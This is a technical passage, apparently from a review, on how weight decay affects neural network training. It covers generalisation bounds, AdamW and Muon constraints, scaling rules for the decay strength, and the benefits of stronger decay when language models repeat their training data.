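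A bound on the generalisation gap that depends only on the architecture, the training algorithm, $\lambda$ and the number of examples must also hold for random labels. The gap there is 90 percentage points, so the bound cannot guarantee a smaller gap for the true labels. This limitation applies to bounds based on uniform stability, which gave the guarantee for ridge regression. It also applies to the usual worst-case bounds based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the networks in a given set can match random labels of $+1$ and $-1$. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues in the other direction that if training could only produce simple functions, random labels would have led to a high training error.

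Zhang and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation, such as an L2 penalty, may improve generalisation but is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Their experiment does not rule out generalisation bounds that depend on the trained weights, since a network may need larger weights to fit random labels than true ones.

### Why the norms multiply

For a linear model with $\|w\|\le M$ and inputs no longer than $B$, the generalisation gap is at most of order $MB/\sqrt n$, whatever the number of weights. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, prove a counterpart for ReLU networks with $L$ layers and one output. If layer $l$ has Frobenius norm at most $M_l$, the Rademacher complexity is at most

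$$\frac{B\left(\sqrt{2L\ln2}+1\right)M_1M_2\cdots M_L}{\sqrt n}.$$

The norms multiply because each layer can amplify the output of the one before. In a network whose hidden layers each have a single neuron, the layers act like one weight vector whose length is the product of the layer norms. For wider networks, the proof removes one layer at a time. Each removal contributes the layer's norm and a factor of 2, so earlier bounds included a factor of $2^L$. Golowich and colleagues put the 2s inside a logarithm, which reduces their combined effect to about $\sqrt L$. They also prove a lower bound that contains the same product of norms, so the product can't be avoided in general.

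An L2 penalty limits the sum of the squared norms, which only weakly limits the product of the norms. With two classes, the logistic loss, $\lambda=0.0005$, 50,000 examples and inputs of length 1, the loss is $\ln 2$ when all weights are zero, so the squared weights at the global minimum add up to at most $2\ln2/\lambda\approx2{,}770$. In a linear model, $M$ is then at most 53 and $MB/\sqrt n$ at most 0.24. In a five-layer network, the product can be as large as $(2{,}770/5)^{5/2}$, or about 7 million, and the bound is about 120,000. Bounding the classification error also requires dividing by the margin, the amount by which the correct class's output exceeds the others. At a margin of 10, the two figures are 0.024 and 12,000, and the second is vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

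The Frobenius norm can also greatly overstate what a layer does. A layer that copies 100 numbers has a Frobenius norm of 10, so ten such layers multiply the bound by $10^{10}$ without changing anything. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, use the spectral norm $\|W\|_\sigma$ instead, which is the most that a layer can stretch any input. Their measure of complexity for a ReLU network is

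$$R=\left(\prod_{l=1}^L\|W_l\|_\sigma\right)\left(\sum_{l=1}^L\left(\frac{\|W_l-M_l\|_{2,1}}{\|W_l\|_\sigma}\right)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_{2,1}$ adds up the lengths of a matrix's rows and the $M_l$ are now reference matrices chosen before training. With high probability, the test error is at most the fraction of training examples with margin below $\gamma$, plus a term of order $R\|X\|/(\gamma n)$ up to logarithms, plus a small term for sampling error. For the ten copying layers, $R$ is about 3,200 if the reference matrices are zero. If they are identity matrices, which suit a residual network, $R$ is zero.

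This bound also contains the product of the layers' spectral norms, because the proof replaces each weight matrix with a nearby one from a finite list. The later layers can magnify the resulting error by up to the product of their spectral norms.

Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 and found that the product of spectral norms closely tracked the generalisation gap, whereas the L2 norm of the weights did not. Dividing the margins by their bound's complexity measure separated networks trained on true labels from those trained on random ones. Weight decay did not visibly improve these normalised margins at any strength they tried. The bound therefore captures part of what makes random labels harder, but it does not support attributing good generalisation to weight decay.

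*Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025) notes that earlier norm-based bounds cannot take advantage of low-rank weights.

Bounds that use rank, like those in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, may suit the L2 penalty better, because stronger decay tends to lower the rank. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) found this drop in rank in trained networks, where moderate decay could improve performance but too much made all the singular values collapse.

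### Bounds that grow with more data

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, show that generalisation bounds can rise with more training data even as the test error falls, which is a more basic problem than looseness. They trained five-layer networks on handwritten digits, one example at a time, until 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. With ten times as much data, the test error fell by a factor of about 2.7, but the bound of Bartlett and colleagues and a similar one rose by a factor of at least 4.8. The product of spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to the number of examples. The bounds behaved better with larger batches.

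Norm-based measures also change with training details that hardly affect performance. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, report that slightly changing the step size or switching between variants of stochastic gradient descent can reverse the trend of the widely used path norm as the training set grows.

Nagarajan and Kolter trace the problem to uniform convergence, the technique behind these bounds. This technique bounds the gap between test and training error for every network in a set, so the bound covers whichever one training produces. They construct a linear classifier that generalises well even though every such bound is nearly vacuous. In their example, a few coordinates of each input determine its label $y=\pm1$, and a very large number of others are noise. One gradient step from zero on $n$ examples gives the weights $\sum_i y_ix_i$.

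On a training example, the informative coordinates contribute 4 to the output in the correct direction. The noise coordinates contribute about 32 more, because the weights contain a copy of that example's own noise. On a new example, the noise contributes almost nothing and the classifier is right. But if we reverse the sign of all the noise in the training set, the outputs become about $4-32=-28$, and the same classifier gets every example wrong. This reversed data set was just as likely to occur as the original, so a uniform bound has to cover it too and cannot guarantee a gap much below 1. Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden neurons, trained to separate two concentric spheres.

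They add that uniform convergence might still work for training with weight decay. In their linear example, however, a strong penalty would not help. As $\lambda$ grows, the ridge solution shrinks towards zero, but its direction approaches $\sum_i y_ix_i$, so it classifies the reversed data set in the same way.

### Certificates that avoid weight norms

Recent bounds get useful numbers from the trained network's predictions. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, train a second, simpler model for which a good bound exists, and count how often the two models disagree on unlabelled data. The network's error is at most the simpler model's error plus the rate of disagreement. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a test error of 5.8%, this guarantees an error of at most 17.4%. Their comparison of methods lists norm-based bounds as computable but vacuous.

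Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, guarantee 12.4% for a ResNet-50 with a test error of 4.3%. They split the training data into five parts and train a network on four of them. On the fifth part, they classify each image by the labels of its nearest neighbours in the network's last hidden layer. Three measured rates then add up to a bound:

- The nearest-neighbour rule is wrong on 5.7% of the held-out images.
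- It disagrees with the network on 1.8% of them.
- That network disagrees with the one trained on all the data on 1.2% of unlabelled images.

The sum is 8.7%, and an allowance for sampling error accounts for the rest. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the guarantee is 44.6% and the test error is 19.4%.

These certificates do little to explain why the network generalises, and none of them contains $\lambda$. With 10,000 labelled test images, applying the same inequality directly to the 4.3% test error guarantees an error of at most about 5.4%. Other recent work deals more directly with the weights. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) states that PAC-Bayesian bounds are non-vacuous in practice, though these bounds usually apply to a network with random noise added to its weights. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026)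 derives bounds specific to the trained network that remain valid when the features change during training.

### Applying decay early or late

In ridge regression, gradient descent reaches the minimum of the final objective regardless of what happened earlier in training. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, tested whether this holds for image classifiers by switching weight decay on or off partway through training. They trained a ResNet-18 and another convolutional network for 200 epochs, mostly on CIFAR-10.

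Weight decay during the first 100 epochs alone gave the ResNet-18 a test error of about 5%, as good as decay throughout. Starting decay at epoch 50 and keeping it on gave about 7%, although the final objective was the same as with decay throughout. Applying decay for only 50 epochs raised test accuracy by 1.92 percentage points when it began at epoch 0, 1.39 at epoch 25, and 0.24 at epoch 50.

Switching decay on or off late in training still changed the weight norm considerably, so the networks had not simply got stuck. A smaller final norm did not mean better generalisation, since the network with decay in epochs 0–50 ended with a larger norm but higher test accuracy than the one with decay in epochs 25–75. The results were similar without batch normalisation, so a higher effective learning rate in scale-invariant layers cannot be the whole explanation.

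Golatkar and colleagues conclude that decay steers the network towards a good region during a critical period early in training. However, early decay could also have mattered more because there was more of it. Each step of decay is proportional to the step size, which shrank by 3% per epoch, so the window from epoch 0 contained about 4.6 times as much decay as the one from epoch 50. With their settings for the ResNet-18, decay after epoch 100 would by itself shrink the weights by only about a quarter. A schedule that cut the step size tenfold every 60 epochs gave similar results but has the same problem. Runs with a constant step size would separate the two explanations, but theirs were inconclusive because the test error was almost twice as high.

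### Noise that does not die out

D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, show that the initial step size affects test error even when the final penalised loss is the same. They trained ResNet-18 networks with large and small step sizes, then lowered the step size to 0.001 in every run. Runs with the same $\lambda$ ended with the same training loss and weight norm, but those that started with a large step size had lower test error.

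Their explanation starts from the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. As in logistic regression, a network without normalisation that classifies every training image correctly can keep lowering this loss by making its weights larger, which shrinks the gradients. With two classes, the derivative of the loss with respect to the output equals, in magnitude, the probability given to the wrong class. As that probability falls from 0.01 to 0.000001, the gradients shrink by a factor of 10,000, and so does the noise from sampling a few examples at a time.

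Weight decay stops the weights from growing. Combined with a large step size, it holds the training loss at a positive level, so the noise persists. D'Angelo and colleagues call this loss stabilisation. They conjecture that, averaged over its fluctuations, the network behaves like a stationary point of

$$\ell(w)+\frac\lambda2\|w\|^2+\eta\,\sigma^2\,\|J(w)\|^2,$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to the weights and $\sigma$ is the size of the loss derivatives. The last term arises because each example's noise points along its own row of the Jacobian. It favours networks whose outputs change little when the weights change.

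To test this, they varied $\eta$ and $\lambda$ on Tiny-ImageNet and averaged the weights over recent steps to remove the noise. Settings with the same product $\eta\lambda$ had similar test errors, and the lowest error was near $\eta\lambda=0.005$. The Jacobian norm fell steadily as the product rose, even past this value, where the regularisation was too strong.

The evidence for the conjecture is mixed. When D'Angelo and colleagues removed the noise by lowering the step size instead of averaging, the final Jacobian norms showed the opposite trend. The dependence on $\eta\lambda$ is also not specific to the conjectured mechanism, because the rotation of normalised weights depends on the same product and a ResNet-18 has normalisation layers. They say in their abstract that weight decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer", but their experiments support the narrower claim that the value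 of the penalised loss does not determine the test error.

### Two dips in test error

As $\lambda$ varies, test error can dip twice in image classifiers, as it can in ridge regression. Yilmaz and Heckel trained a five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels corrupted. As they weakened the penalty, the test error fell, rose and then fell again, and the two dips were equally low. They also saw this double descent in a ResNet-18 with noisy labels, and in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100 without added noise.

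In ridge regression with many more examples than weights, Yilmaz and Heckel explain the shape by adding up one curve per feature. A feature with variance $s_i^2$ and true weight $\theta_i$ contributes approximately

$$s_i^2\theta_i^2\left(\frac{\lambda}{s_i^2+\lambda}\right)^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(\frac{s_i^2}{s_i^2+\lambda}\right)^2$$

to the test error, where $\sigma^2$ is now the noise variance. The first term is the bias from shrinking the weight, and the second is the effect of noise. Their sum is lowest at $\lambda=\sigma^2/(n\theta_i^2)$. In their two-feature example the true weights are 1.5 and 10, so the best $\lambda$ for the first feature is 44 times the best for the second, and the total has two dips. Giving each feature its own $\lambda$ lines up the minima and lowers the best achievable error.

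They then tried a separate $\lambda$ for each layer of a two-layer ReLU network. A stronger penalty on the second layer removed the double descent and improved the best test error. The ridge theory does not explain this, even if the network is linearised, because the effect occurred outside the kernel regime.

The global minimum does not explain it either. With strengths $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ for the two layers, the smallest penalty for a neuron is $\sqrt{\lambda_1\lambda_2}\,|a|\|w\|$, by the balancing argument for two scalars. For a network without biases, the functions at the global minima therefore depend only on the product $\lambda_1\lambda_2$. Fixing the ratio $\lambda_1/\lambda_2$ would only shift the curve of test error along a logarithmic axis. The separate penalties must have changed which solution gradient descent reached, or how close it came to one.

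### Sharpness and the edge of stability

Weight decay also affects the sharpness of the regions that training passes through. In full-batch training, sharpness usually rises to about $2/\eta$, the limit of stability for a quadratic loss, and hovers there while the loss keeps falling unevenly. Researchers call this the edge of stability. Above the limit, the weights oscillate along the sharpest direction with growing amplitude, and large oscillations push them towards regions of lower sharpness.

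In the fully connected network of Saether and colleagues, trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, sharpness settled near 80 and not at the predicted $2/\eta-\lambda=99.98$. To explain the difference, Saether and colleagues model three effects on the sharpness $S(w)$. Fitting the data raises it at a rate $\alpha=-\nabla\ell\cdot\nabla S$, decay changes it at a rate $-\lambda\,w\cdot\nabla S$, and oscillations of amplitude $x$ lower it at a rate $\beta x^2/2$, for some constant $\beta$. At the usual limit, these effects balance when

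$$\frac{\beta x^2}{2}=\alpha+\lambda^2-\lambda\,w\cdot\nabla S .$$

If $w\cdot\nabla S$ exceeds $\alpha/\lambda+\lambda$, the right-hand side is negative, so no oscillation can satisfy the equation. Weight decay then reduces sharpness faster than fitting the data raises it, and sharpness settles below the usual limit.

Homogeneity gives a rough estimate of the size of this effect. For a ReLU network of degree $k$ that nearly fits its data under the squared loss, multiplying the weights by $c$ multiplies the sharpness $S$ by about $c^{2(k-1)}$, so $w\cdot\nabla S\approx2(k-1)S$. With three layers ($k=3$), a sharpness of 100 and $\lambda=0.02$, decay lowers sharpness at a rate of about 8. In a scale-invariant network, $w\cdot\nabla S=-2S$, so decay raises sharpness. This may be why Golatkar and colleagues found that decay increased a measure of curvature in their batch-normalised networks while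 improving test accuracy.

In a fully connected network with $\lambda=0.015$, Saether and colleagues found that $w\cdot\nabla S$ passed the critical value before sharpness reached $2/\eta$. In a convolutional network with $\lambda=0.02$, it stayed below the critical value while sharpness rose. In this case, their model predicts that decay acts like friction, so the oscillations in sharpness die out exponentially at a rate proportional to $\lambda$. This matches the damped oscillations they observed. Decay also slowed the initial rise in sharpness in both networks.

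At a sharpness of 80, the loss still rose on some steps and the sharpness still oscillated, so training was not stable in the ordinary sense. The simplified model, in contrast, has no steady oscillation beyond the critical value of $\lambda$. Raising $\lambda$ past that value did not harm the test loss.

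## Language models trained with AdamW

Developers train most large language models with AdamW, whose weight decay is not equivalent to an L2 penalty. It is therefore unclear what objective, if any, AdamW minimises. The evidence on the decay's benefits also depends on how often training repeats the data.

### Two ways to add decay to Adam

For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient $g$ and another of its square:

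$$m\leftarrow\beta_1m+(1-\beta_1)g,\qquad v\leftarrow\beta_2v+(1-\beta_2)g^2 .$$

Leaving aside some small corrections, it then moves the weight by $\eta m/\sqrt v$. With an L2 penalty, the gradient includes the penalty's term:

$$g=\nabla\ell(w)+\lambda w,\qquad w\leftarrow w-\eta\frac{m}{\sqrt v}.$$

AdamW keeps that term out of the averages and shrinks the weight directly:

$$g=\nabla\ell(w),\qquad w\leftarrow(1-\eta\lambda)\,w-\eta\frac{m}{\sqrt v}.$$

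Adam with an L2 penalty divides the penalty's gradient by $\sqrt v$, so it shrinks weights with large gradients less. Suppose two weights both equal 1, and their loss gradients fluctuate around zero with typical sizes of 10 and 0.1. Let $\eta=0.001$ and $\lambda=0.01$. The L2 penalty then shrinks the first weight by one part in a million per step and the second by one part in 10,000, so halving them takes about 690,000 and 6,900 steps respectively. AdamW shrinks both by one part in 100,000 per step and halves them in about 69,000 steps.

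*Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, which introduced AdamW, proves that no L2 coefficient makes Adam with an L2 penalty equivalent to AdamW when the scaling differs between weights. If $\sqrt v$ stayed fixed at $s_i$ for each weight $w_i$, AdamW's decay would match a weighted penalty, $\frac\lambda2\sum_i s_iw_i^2$. In the example, where $s_1=10$ and $s_2=0.1$, this penalty is $\frac\lambda2(10w_1^2+0.1w_2^2)$. But $\sqrt v$ changes at every step, so the penalty would have to change too. In the paper's image-classification experiments, AdamW's test error was about 15% lower, in relative terms, than Adam's with an L2 penalty.

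### A limit on the largest weight

Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, identify a fixed problem that AdamW's limits do satisfy. They assume full-batch gradients, $\beta_1\le\beta_2$, and step sizes that never increase but have an infinite sum. If AdamW converges under these conditions, its limit satisfies the first-order optimality conditions for minimising the training loss alone, subject to

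$$|w_i|\le\frac1\lambda\quad\text{for every weight.}$$

If the loss is convex, the limit is a minimiser of this constrained problem.

The reason is easiest to see when $m/\sqrt v$ is just the sign of the gradient, which is roughly true without noise. The update is then

$$w\leftarrow(1-\eta\lambda)\,w+\eta\lambda\left(-\frac{\operatorname{sign}(g)}{\lambda}\right),$$

which moves the weights a fraction $\eta\lambda$ of the way towards a corner of the cube $|w_i|\le1/\lambda$. Weights inside the cube can never leave it. This is the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a standard method for constrained optimisation. At a limit, any weight with a nonzero gradient must sit at the edge of the cube, and every other weight must have a gradient of zero.

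Ridge regression is equivalent to capping $\|w\|$ at a value that depends on the data, whereas AdamW's cap is known in advance. AdamW's cap is also much looser, because it does not affect the optimality conditions if the loss has a minimum inside the cube. In an overparameterised model, every interpolating solution inside the cube satisfies these conditions.

For a linear model with one example, $x=(2,1)$ and $y=3$, and $\lambda=0.1$, ridge regression gives weights of about $(1.18,\,0.59)$. Xie and Li's conditions allow any point on the line $2w_1+w_2=3$ with both weights between −10 and 10, such as $(-2,7)$, but if AdamW converges, it ends at $(1,1)$. The first weight's gradient is always twice the second's, and dividing by $\sqrt v$ removes the difference, so both weights receive the same update apart from weight decay, which multiplies $w_1-w_2$ by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step. Of all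 the solutions that fit the example exactly, $(1,1)$ has the smallest maximum absolute weight, whereas ridge regression approaches the one with the smallest L2 norm as $\lambda$ goes to 0.

The guaranteed convergence is also slower than the geometric rate of ridge regression. For a smooth convex loss and suitably decreasing step sizes, Xie and Li prove that the sign-based method with decay closes the gap to the constrained minimum at a rate of order $1/(\lambda^2t)$ after $t$ steps. They leave rates for AdamW itself to future work.

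In experiments with a small two-layer transformer, trained full-batch on a standard language data set with $\lambda=1$ and $\lambda=2$, the largest weight settled below the bound of $1/\lambda$ when $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ were equal, and also with $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.95$. It did not stay below the bound with the common defaults of $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.999$. The theory does not guarantee the bound in that case, because the step size of about 0.003 is too large for such a slow average of squared gradients.

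Large language models train on small, noisy batches, and Xie and Li doubt that weights reach the bound when the noise is large. A rough calculation shows what happens instead. Noise makes $\sqrt v$ much larger than the average gradient, so the average update is well below 1. A weight stops drifting when

$$\nabla\ell(w)+\lambda\sqrt v\,w=0,$$

which is the stationarity condition for the weighted L2 penalty above. For the loss $\frac12(w-3)^2$ with $\lambda=0.1$, the weight settles at 3 without noise, at about 2.72 if the gradient noise has standard deviation 1, and at about 1.49 if it has standard deviation 10. So noise brings back some of the shrinkage that the constraint alone does not provide.

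### Muon and the spectral norm

Muon, a newer optimiser that competes with AdamW for training language models, treats each weight matrix as a whole. It averages the gradients and then sets all the singular values of the result to 1, much as the sign-based method sets every entry to 1 or −1. Chen, Li and Liu (2025), in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, show that with decoupled weight decay it solves the corresponding problem,

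$$\min_W\ \ell(W)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|W\|_\sigma\le\frac1\lambda,$$

where $\|W\|_\sigma$ is the spectral norm, the largest singular value.

Their proof has two stages. In the first, any excess of the matrix's spectral norm over $1/\lambda$ shrinks by a factor of $1-\eta\lambda$ per step. Once the matrix is within the bound it stays there, and the second stage measures progress with a quantity that combines the loss and the momentum. With suitably decreasing step sizes, Muon converges to points that satisfy the first-order conditions of the constrained problem. Unlike the AdamW theorem, this one covers noisy gradients and does not assume convergence. *Muon as a Residual Connection* describes a related result by Sfyraki and Wang, who derived the same constraint in 2025 by identifying Muon with a stochastic Frank–Wolfe method.

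A bound on spectral norms gives only a weak guarantee of generalisation through the margin bound of Bartlett and colleagues, which contains the product of those norms. At $\lambda=0.1$ each matrix can have a spectral norm of 10, so the product over ten layers can reach $10^{10}$.

The decay also does not speed up convergence in the known theory. *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) proves that decay keeps the weights bounded when $\eta\le1/\lambda$, but obtains the same asymptotic rate with and without it. Decay may be needed in practice because the weights grow. In *Muown*, Lion, Hübler and colleagues (2026) find that spectral norms drift upward under Muon without decay because the matrices' rows grow longer. Controlling the row lengths directly made training less sensitive to the choice of decay.

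### Lower training loss in a single pass

D'Angelo and colleagues found that weight decay lowered the training loss of a language model. By contrast, in the classical account, a penalty reduces the generalisation gap at the expense of a higher training loss. The minimiser of the penalised loss cannot have a lower training loss than the minimiser of the training loss alone.

They trained GPT-2 with 124 million weights for 50,000 steps on about 3.3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. That is 26 tokens per weight, and the model saw almost all of them only once. The final training loss was lower with $\lambda=0.1$ or $0.3$ than with no decay. The generalisation gap was close to zero even without decay, so there was almost no overfitting for a penalty to prevent. Hoffmann and colleagues had already found in 2022 that decay lowered the loss of larger models by about 0.02, mostly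 late in training.

This does not contradict the classical inequality, which compares exact minimisers, because a single pass ends long before training reaches one. The final loss therefore depends on how fast training lowers it. D'Angelo and colleagues attribute the gain to the higher effective learning rate that decay produces, as in networks with normalisation layers. For AdamW this rate is roughly $\eta/\|w\|$, because the length of its steps depends little on the size of the gradient. A higher rate makes the influence of the starting point fade faster but also amplifies the gradient noise. Runs with decay therefore have a higher loss for much of training, then reach a lower loss than runs without it as the schedule lowers the step size and the noise subsides.

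To test this, they trained a model without weight decay, using a step-size schedule that reproduced the effective learning rate of the runs with decay. The loss curves matched throughout. An ordinary L2 penalty also lowered the training loss, so this effect does not depend on using AdamW instead of Adam.

The match held only in 32-bit precision. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format widely used to save time and memory, the model with the matched schedule diverged partway through training. The format stores seven binary digits of the fraction, so the next number after 1 is about 1.008. In a separate test with longer text passages and a step size of 0.001, all three bfloat16 runs without decay diverged late in training, while training in 32-bit precision was stable. Lowering the step size to 0.0006 prevented the divergence but slowed training. Adding decay at the larger step size also prevented it and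 gave a lower final loss.

### Decay as an averaging time

Developers of large models cannot afford to tune $\lambda$ at full scale, so they need a rule for extrapolating from small runs. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay*, base one on the rearrangement that gave the Frank–Wolfe step. If $u_t=m/\sqrt v$ is the update at step $t$, then

$$w_t=(1-\eta\lambda)\,w_{t-1}+\eta\lambda\left(-\frac{u_t}{\lambda}\right).$$

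The weights are thus a moving average of past updates, scaled by $-1/\lambda$. Updates older than about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps contribute little. With D'Angelo and colleagues' default step size of 0.0006 and $\lambda=0.1$, this cutoff is about 17,000 steps, a third of their run.

Wang and Aitchison propose keeping the averaging time constant fixed when it is measured in epochs. With a fixed batch size and step size, the best $\lambda$ should then be inversely proportional to the size of the data set. They confirmed this trend for two image classifiers on subsets of ImageNet, and for a language model with 124 million weights trained for about four epochs on a quarter, half and all of a web-text data set.

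This trend alone does not show that averaging is the right explanation. In the ridge problem of Nakkiran and colleagues, the best penalty on the averaged-error scale is also proportional to $1/n$, for purely statistical reasons. Batch size distinguishes the two explanations better, because the best ridge penalty does not depend on it, whereas keeping the averaging time fixed in tokens requires $\lambda$ to grow in proportion to it.

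Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, found this proportionality in a model with 610 million weights, for batches from 63 to 2,016 sequences. Tuning $\lambda$ gave a lower loss than tuning the step size at six of eight batch sizes, but most of the gains were small. At the largest batch size, the loss was 2.891 with a tuned $\lambda$ and 2.923 with a tuned step size.

They also found that the averaging time should not stay a constant fraction of the run. Let $N$ be the number of weights, $D$ the number of training tokens and $B$ the batch size in tokens. The averaging time as a fraction of the run is

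$$\tau=\frac{B}{\eta\lambda D},$$

and in single-pass training its best value was proportional to about $(D/N)^{-0.5}$. Solving for $\lambda$ gives

$$\lambda\ \propto\ \frac{B}{\eta\sqrt{ND}}.$$

Doubling the data for a given model therefore divides the best $\lambda$ by about 1.4, whereas Wang and Aitchison's rule would divide it by 2. The law also predicted good values for larger runs not used to fit it, including one with 3.3 billion weights. Part of the disagreement may arise because Wang and Aitchison trained for several epochs.

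The averaging time also matters when a model gets wider. The popular scaling method muP lowers the step size in inverse proportion to width, so that the best base step size found on a narrow model still works on a wide one. With a fixed $\lambda$, quadrupling the width then quadruples the averaging time. Wang and Aitchison recommend raising $\lambda$ in proportion to width, which keeps $\eta\lambda$ constant.

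*Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) tests a similar remedy called independent weight decay, which multiplies the weights by $1-\lambda$ at each step, regardless of the learning rate. In language models up to width 2,048, trained on 20 billion tokens, the best learning rate transferred well between widths only with independent decay. It transferred poorly in longer runs with ordinary AdamW decay, and the results without decay were in between. According to the paper, decay is a central mechanism behind this transfer, which people usually credit to muP. These results do not depend on decay reducing overfitting.

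### Stronger decay when data repeat

The strongest evidence that decay can also act as a regulariser comes from models that are large relative to their data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that limited training to 200 million tokens of web text but allowed any number of epochs. With the usual decay of 0.1, held-out loss eventually rose as they added epochs. At the same decay, a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million, even after they tuned the step size and number of epochs for each. They then tuned the decay as well.

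| Weights | Epochs | Step size | Best weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 16 | 0.003 | 0.8 |
| 300 million | 16 | 0.003 | 1.6 |
| 600 million | 8 | 0.001 | 3.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 8 | 0.001 | 3.2 |

The best weight decay for the two largest models was 32 times the usual value. With decay tuned, held-out loss fell steadily with model size, along a fitted curve that approaches 3.43. The best loss with the usual recipe was about 3.75. The 1.4-billion-weight model did as well as the usual recipe would with roughly twice the data. Kim and colleagues relate the steady fall in loss to the ridge regression theory in which a well-tuned penalty removes double descent.

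Another of their results has a parallel in ridge regression. When they averaged the predictions of several independently trained models, the best settings had about half as much weight decay and twice as many epochs per model as for a single model. Averaging reduces the variance between models, so each one needs less shrinkage.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured both sides of the trade-off. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion weights, for up to 16 epochs. In a single epoch, a decay of 1.0 gave a higher held-out loss than 0.1 at every compute budget. To measure overfitting, they added a term to a standard formula for the loss,

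$$P\,R\,\frac NU,$$

where $R$ is the number of epochs after the first, $U$ is the number of unique tokens and $P$ is a fitted constant. Raising the decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced $P$ by about 70%. In this formula, the model can then repeat its data about 3.3 times as often for the same amount of overfitting.

The better setting therefore depends on the compute budget. With 500 million unique tokens and $10^{19}$ arithmetic operations, the weaker decay gave a slightly lower perplexity (the exponential of the loss), 18.52 against 18.75. With three times the compute, the stronger decay gave the lower perplexity, 16.63 against 18.16. In each case they used the model size and number of epochs that their formula recommended for that decay, so these results compare whole training configurations rather than decay alone.

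Much of the apparent advantage of diffusion language models over ordinary ones on repeated data came from too little regularisation in the ordinary models. Diffusion models learn to fill in randomly masked tokens, while ordinary models predict the next token. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, reproduced the advantage with 257 million weights, 100 million tokens and a decay of 0.1. The held-out loss was 3.60 for the diffusion model and 3.88 for the ordinary one. Tuned strong decay lowered these to 3.48 and 3.42 respectively. Adding random masking to an ordinary model still helped a little, lowering the loss from 3.347 to 3.317 at 1.4 billion weights.

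These results are hard to reconcile with D'Angelo and colleagues' claim that decay is never useful as an explicit regulariser, which they soften to "seldom" in their conclusion. Their language-model experiments used almost no repeated data, so they could not have revealed this benefit. However, the smaller norm may not be what lowers the held-out loss, because strong decay also raises the effective learning rate. Kim and colleagues tuned the peak step size in both recipes, which makes a simple step-size explanation less likely but does not rule out a benefit from a different schedule. A more direct test would be to train on repeated data without decay while matching the effective learning rate, as D'Angelo and colleagues did for a single pass over the data.

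Gradient noise can replace some of the weight decay. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained models with 153 million to 1.5 billion weights on one billion unique tokens and also tuned the batch size. For the largest model, reducing the batch from 512 to 64 sequences lowered the best held-out loss from 3.124 to 2.977. At 64 sequences, a decay of 0.3 was best after one epoch and remained best for as long as further training helped. Tuning the decay mattered more for large batches and when data were scarcer. Min suggests that small batches regularise through noise. Bergsma and colleagues' rule gives another reason why smaller batches need less decay, since under that rule 0.3 at 64 sequences would be equivalent to 2.4 at 512.

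Even at the small batch size, extra weight decay helped in one place, the embeddings. These are the vectors that represent individual tokens, and developers often exempt them from decay. When Min reshuffled documents into new sequences every epoch, applying decay to the embeddings as well lowered the largest model's loss from 2.971 to 2.951 and raised the best number of epochs from 24 to 32.

The benefit does not seem to extend to models that have already been trained on a lot of data. Weight decay did not help when Kim and colleagues continued training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on repeated passes over 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. In the fine-tuning experiments of *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), weight decay had a small and noisy effect on the loss.
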